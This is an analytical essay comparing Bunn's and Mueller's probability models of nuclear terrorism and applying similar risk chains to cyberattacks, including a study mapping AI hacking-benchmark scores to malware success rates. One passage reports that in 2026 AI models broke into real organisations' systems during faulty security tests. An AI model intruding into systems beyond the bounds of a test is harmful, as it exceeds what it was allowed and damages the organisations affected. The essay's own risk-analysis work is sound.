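### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

Some early models of nuclear theft gave every facility a fixed chance of losing material, so the risk grew with the number of facilities. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) instead assumes that a few terrorist groups make a few attempts. These groups would probably choose the least secure site they could find. Security at the worst-guarded sites therefore matters most, and a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with enough for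 ten.

Bunn's illustrative inputs are two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, or 0.6 attempts a year in total. Each attempt follows one of four routes:

| Route to a bomb or its material | Share of attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% |
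| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying each route's share by its chance of success and adding up the results gives the overall chance of success at this stage:

4% + 9% + 6% + 1% = 20%

In this calculation the article prints the success rate for supply by a state as 0.5, but only 0.05 gives the published result. Bunn puts the chance of then producing a working bomb at 40%, and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70%. An attempt therefore succeeds 5.6% of the time, and the annual chance of a nuclear attack is

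1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 3.4%

That comes to 29% over ten years, which happens to match the average answer in the Lugar survey. Bunn values the damage from an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is well over $100 billion a year.

Only a few of these inputs are based on data. Bunn counts three to six known attempts in the previous 15 years, or a 10% to 20% chance per year for each of two groups. Bunn uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using the recorded attempts alone would give a ten-year risk of 11% to 21%. The success rates are mostly judgement. Countries had confirmed 18 seizures of stolen bomb material by 2005, but none of the known thefts seems to have come close to a sale to a real buyer. Bunn accepts that a 20% success rate on the black market may look too high.

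The result is sensitive to such choices. Halving both the chance of building a bomb and the chance of success on every route would cut the ten-year risk to 8%. Bunn argues that even a 1% risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year, enough to justify substantial spending on prevention.

Bunn also uses the model to compare policies, but makes a mistake in one of the comparisons. He calculates that a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the success rate of the others by 40% would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. He used the 3.4% annual risk where he needed the 5.6% chance per attempt, and the correct answer is about 15%. In another of his examples, better security at nuclear sites reduces the risk to 14%. The two policies are therefore about equally effective, although the published figures make counterterrorism look clearly better.

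### Mueller's twenty hurdles

The political scientist John Mueller also multiplies probabilities and concludes that the danger is negligible. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) lists 20 hurdles a group would have to clear, from finding poorly guarded uranium and corrupting insiders to building a bomb in secret and getting it to a target. If terrorists had a 50% chance of clearing each hurdle, which Mueller considers absurdly generous, their chance of success would be 1 in 1,048,576. With a one in three chance at each hurdle, it would be about 1 in 3.5 billion.

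With Bunn's rate of attempts and estimate of the damage, Mueller's first figure implies an expected loss of about $2 million a year, and the second about $700 a year. Nearly all of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's results comes from the chance that an attempt succeeds. They hardly differ on how many attempts to expect. Mueller doubts that many terrorists want a bomb but can imagine "a dozen or so" attempts, which is what Bunn's rate produces in 20 years.

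To get Bunn's 5.6% from 20 hurdles, a group would need an 87% chance at each. The choice between 50% and 87% per hurdle changes the answer about 59,000-fold, and nobody has data precise enough to settle it. Sorting Mueller's hurdles roughly into Bunn's three stages shows where they disagree most:

| Stage | Mueller's hurdles | Chance at 50% per hurdle | Bunn's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 5 | 3.1% | 20% |
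| Moving it and building a bomb | 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| Delivering and detonating the bomb | 5 | 3.1% | 70% |
| Whole attempt | 20 | 0.0001% | 5.6% |

Mueller's estimate of the overall chance of success depends on how finely the task is divided into hurdles. Mueller says one of the hurdles could just as well be counted as three. Giving each of the three a 50% chance would cut the overall chance to a quarter of its value, although the task would be no harder. With only three hurdles at 50% each, the chance of success is 12.5%, more than double Bunn's estimate.

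The calculation also treats the hurdles as independent. Mueller admits that some may be linked but argues that even a thousandfold correction would leave the odds at one in 3.5 million. That correction may be far too small. Suppose one group in a hundred is so well organised that it has a 90% chance at every hurdle, while the rest have a one-in-three chance. The average chance at the first hurdle is still about 34%, but the overall chance of success is about one in 820, more than four million times Mueller's uncorrected figure.

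The calculation also gives a group only one try at each hurdle. If the group had three tries at each, with a 50% chance each time, its chance of clearing all 20 would be about 7%, slightly above Bunn's estimate. Allowing three tries at every hurdle is too generous, because a betrayal or a police raid would end the project, but a group that fails to bribe one guard might be able to approach another.

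Bunn's broad stages have the opposite weakness, since they can hide how many steps have to succeed. A 40% chance of building a bomb requires a 91% chance at each of the ten hurdles in that stage, which is high for a secret project whose members have never built one. Specialists disagree about this stage in particular. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, a short version of Mueller's argument in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites two Swiss physicists who think a terrorist group could hardly build a bomb. Bunn cites a 1977 US government study that concluded a small group possibly could.

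The absence of an attack since 2006 is only weak evidence for Mueller's estimate over Bunn's. Even at Bunn's 3.4% a year, there would be a 50% chance of no attack in 20 years, so the record is only about twice as likely if Mueller is right. A small doubt about Mueller's estimate would also undermine his policy conclusion. A reader who gives his one in a million a 99% chance of being right, and Bunn's figure a 1% chance, should still expect a loss of more than $1 billion a year.

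Mueller argues only that some risks are small enough to accept, and does not oppose all precautions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 10,000 over ten years, "not the most comforting". Mueller replies that there must be some level at which people would stop worrying, perhaps one in a million per attempt. The principle is reasonable, but applying it requires more confidence in the one-in-a-million estimate than the calculation can support.

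### The evidence on nuclear terrorism

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies report requested by Congress, examines how analysts estimate these risks and finds a "fundamental lack of direct evidence". Researchers have plenty of data on terrorism in general and some on attempts to get nuclear weapons. But data on whether a group that had the material could build, deliver and detonate a bomb are "simply not available". Bunn and Mueller disagree most about those stages.

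Data on theft are better but hard to interpret. Authorities seized kilograms of stolen bomb material several times in the 1990s. The last well-documented seizure of highly enriched uranium, in Moldova in 2011, involved a few tens of grams. Thieves may have stopped obtaining such material, or enough for a bomb may still be missing. Nobody knows what share of the stolen material the police have intercepted. Analysts disagree about whether the risk of nuclear terrorism is rising or falling.

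An estimate of a site's security based on its equipment and rules can also be badly wrong. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. A new alarm system, combined with the old one to save money, had been producing about ten times as many false alarms as before. In every theft of bomb material where investigators know what happened, insiders carried it out or helped.

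The evidence on intent is just as open to interpretation. The National Academies committee writes that al-Qaeda pursued nuclear weapons and carried out tests with conventional explosives. In Issues in Science and Technology, Mueller cites a budget found on a computer the group left in Afghanistan in 2001, which set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research into weapons of mass destruction, mainly for crude chemical work. Both accounts can be true, since a group can want a bomb and spend almost nothing on getting one. Bunn's model requires a yearly probability of a "significant" attempt, and analysts could disagree about whether al-Qaeda's efforts count as one.

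The committee doubts that a single figure for the overall risk is of much value for policy. It considers risk analysis more useful for narrower questions, such as which nuclear facilities to inspect and how often, or whether a border detector would pick up a given level of radiation. Engineers can test a detector thousands of times, but a government also has to decide how much to spend on nuclear security as a whole, and it can't work that out from detector tests.

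The National Academies had mostly concluded in earlier reports that analysts could not feasibly model an adversary's intentions with methods such as probabilistic risk assessment. But in a 2016 report on the Fukushima accident, they accepted that risk assessments could include intentions.

### Why cyberattacks are easier to estimate

Companies log many of the cyberattacks they block, and investigators study many of those that succeed. Ransoms, repair bills and insurance claims show how much the damage cost. The record is incomplete, because victims may hide a break-in and the most skilled intruders may never be noticed. Still, far more cyberattacks are recorded in a month than biological attacks in a decade.

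For a nuclear bomb or an epidemic, analysts usually ask how likely even one is. They can assume that many cybercrimes will succeed, so they ask instead how many there will be and what they will cost.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attack ten large companies a year. They get into the company's systems in 20% of attempts, install working malware in 25% of those cases, and go on to steal money or data in 40% of the rest. The expected number of successful attacks is

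100 × 10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 20

If AI raised the 25% figure to 35%, the number would rise to 28. A little over two years of complete records would typically be enough to favour one rate over the other by 20 to 1. A similar comparison between two rates of deliberate epidemics would take about 350 years without an epidemic.

A rise from 20 to 28 would not prove that AI was the cause, since criminals might have made more attempts or companies might have neglected their defences. Investigators could separate these explanations by recording how far each attack got. About 120 recorded attempts at the malware step would usually be enough to distinguish a 35% success rate from a 25% one. They would have to compare similar targets, because defenders use AI too, and better defences could hide an improvement in attackers' skill.

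### From benchmark scores to successful attacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has used a model with this structure to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that sends targeted phishing messages to staff at a large American company in the S&P 500 index. The paper's risk chain has six parts: the number of such groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting in, the chance of developing and installing malware, the chance of achieving the group's aims, and the economic damage from a successful attack.

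Murray and colleagues estimated only the malware step. Professional forecasters in an earlier study had put its chance of success without AI at 25%. Murray and colleagues then showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success if that were the hardest task the attackers' AI model could solve.

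The answers implied a 30% to 35% chance for the leading models of 2024 and a 40% to 65% chance for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If the other parts of the chain stayed the same, expected losses would rise in proportion to the probability of this step, by 20% to 40% in the first case and by 60% to 160% in the second.

These estimates come from a two-hour online workshop in which only seven experts answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Some participants felt that ordering the tasks by difficulty pushed their answers upwards.

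The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. On the fourth of the five tasks, three people in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while two in the other gave 33%. The first group thought a model that could solve hard puzzles would help many criminals a great deal because they lack technical skill. The second group objected that a real attack involves many connected problems rather than isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best from an AI model.

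Specialists in biology similarly disagree about whether a model that answers virology questions well can help a novice in the lab. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks, including trials that compare people with and without AI, because they conclude that more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve the issue.

The second group's objection became weaker in 2026, when AI companies' models broke into real organisations' systems during faulty security tests, which took more than the ability to solve isolated puzzles. The estimate of 30% to 35% for the models of 2024 is therefore probably too low for the best current ones. But those incidents do not show how often criminals would succeed with the same models, because a criminal also has to get past the developer's safeguards, choose a target and collect the money.

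The study's percentages also assume that the attackers have access to the model. If a model raised the chance of success to 65% but only half of the groups could use it, the average would be 45%. Safeguards could keep the average down by limiting access, though less so if criminals could download a model of similar ability.

### What the cyber record can teach about biology

Analysts can use cyberattacks to test the kind of judgement they have to rely on in biology. Experts could predict how much a new AI model will raise criminals' success rate, then compare their predictions with the next year's attacks. If they consistently overestimated the effect of models with high test scores, analysts would have reason to discount similar forecasts about viruses. The discount could not be exact, because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas a novice in a laboratory still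 has to do the work by hand.

The record could also show whether easier tools create more attackers. Righetti guesses that substantial help from AI would double the rate at which people without biology PhDs try to start an epidemic. Cybercrime investigators could count how many new groups appear after a capable model becomes available, and how many of them have no known history of hacking. But most of those groups would want money, and an epidemic offers no obvious way to make any. Their response to easier tools would be a poor guide to the response of people who want to kill strangers, and would probably be much stronger.

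The record of frequent small cyberattacks is a poor guide to the risk of the largest ones. Suppose ordinary cyberattacks cost $1 billion a year, and each year also carries a 0.5% chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion, perhaps by shutting down power across a continent. The rare attack adds $5 billion a year to the expected loss, five times as much as all the ordinary attacks combined. But ten years of records would have a 95% chance of containing no such attack, and an insurer who relied on them would set premiums far too low.

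Extending a heavy-tailed curve from small cyberattacks to a large one would help only if the large attack were the same kind of event on a larger scale. A cyberattack on a continent's power supply might require a state's resources and a motive that ordinary criminals do not have. To estimate its probability, an analyst would have to break it into steps and estimate the probability of each, as Bunn and Mueller did for nuclear terrorism.
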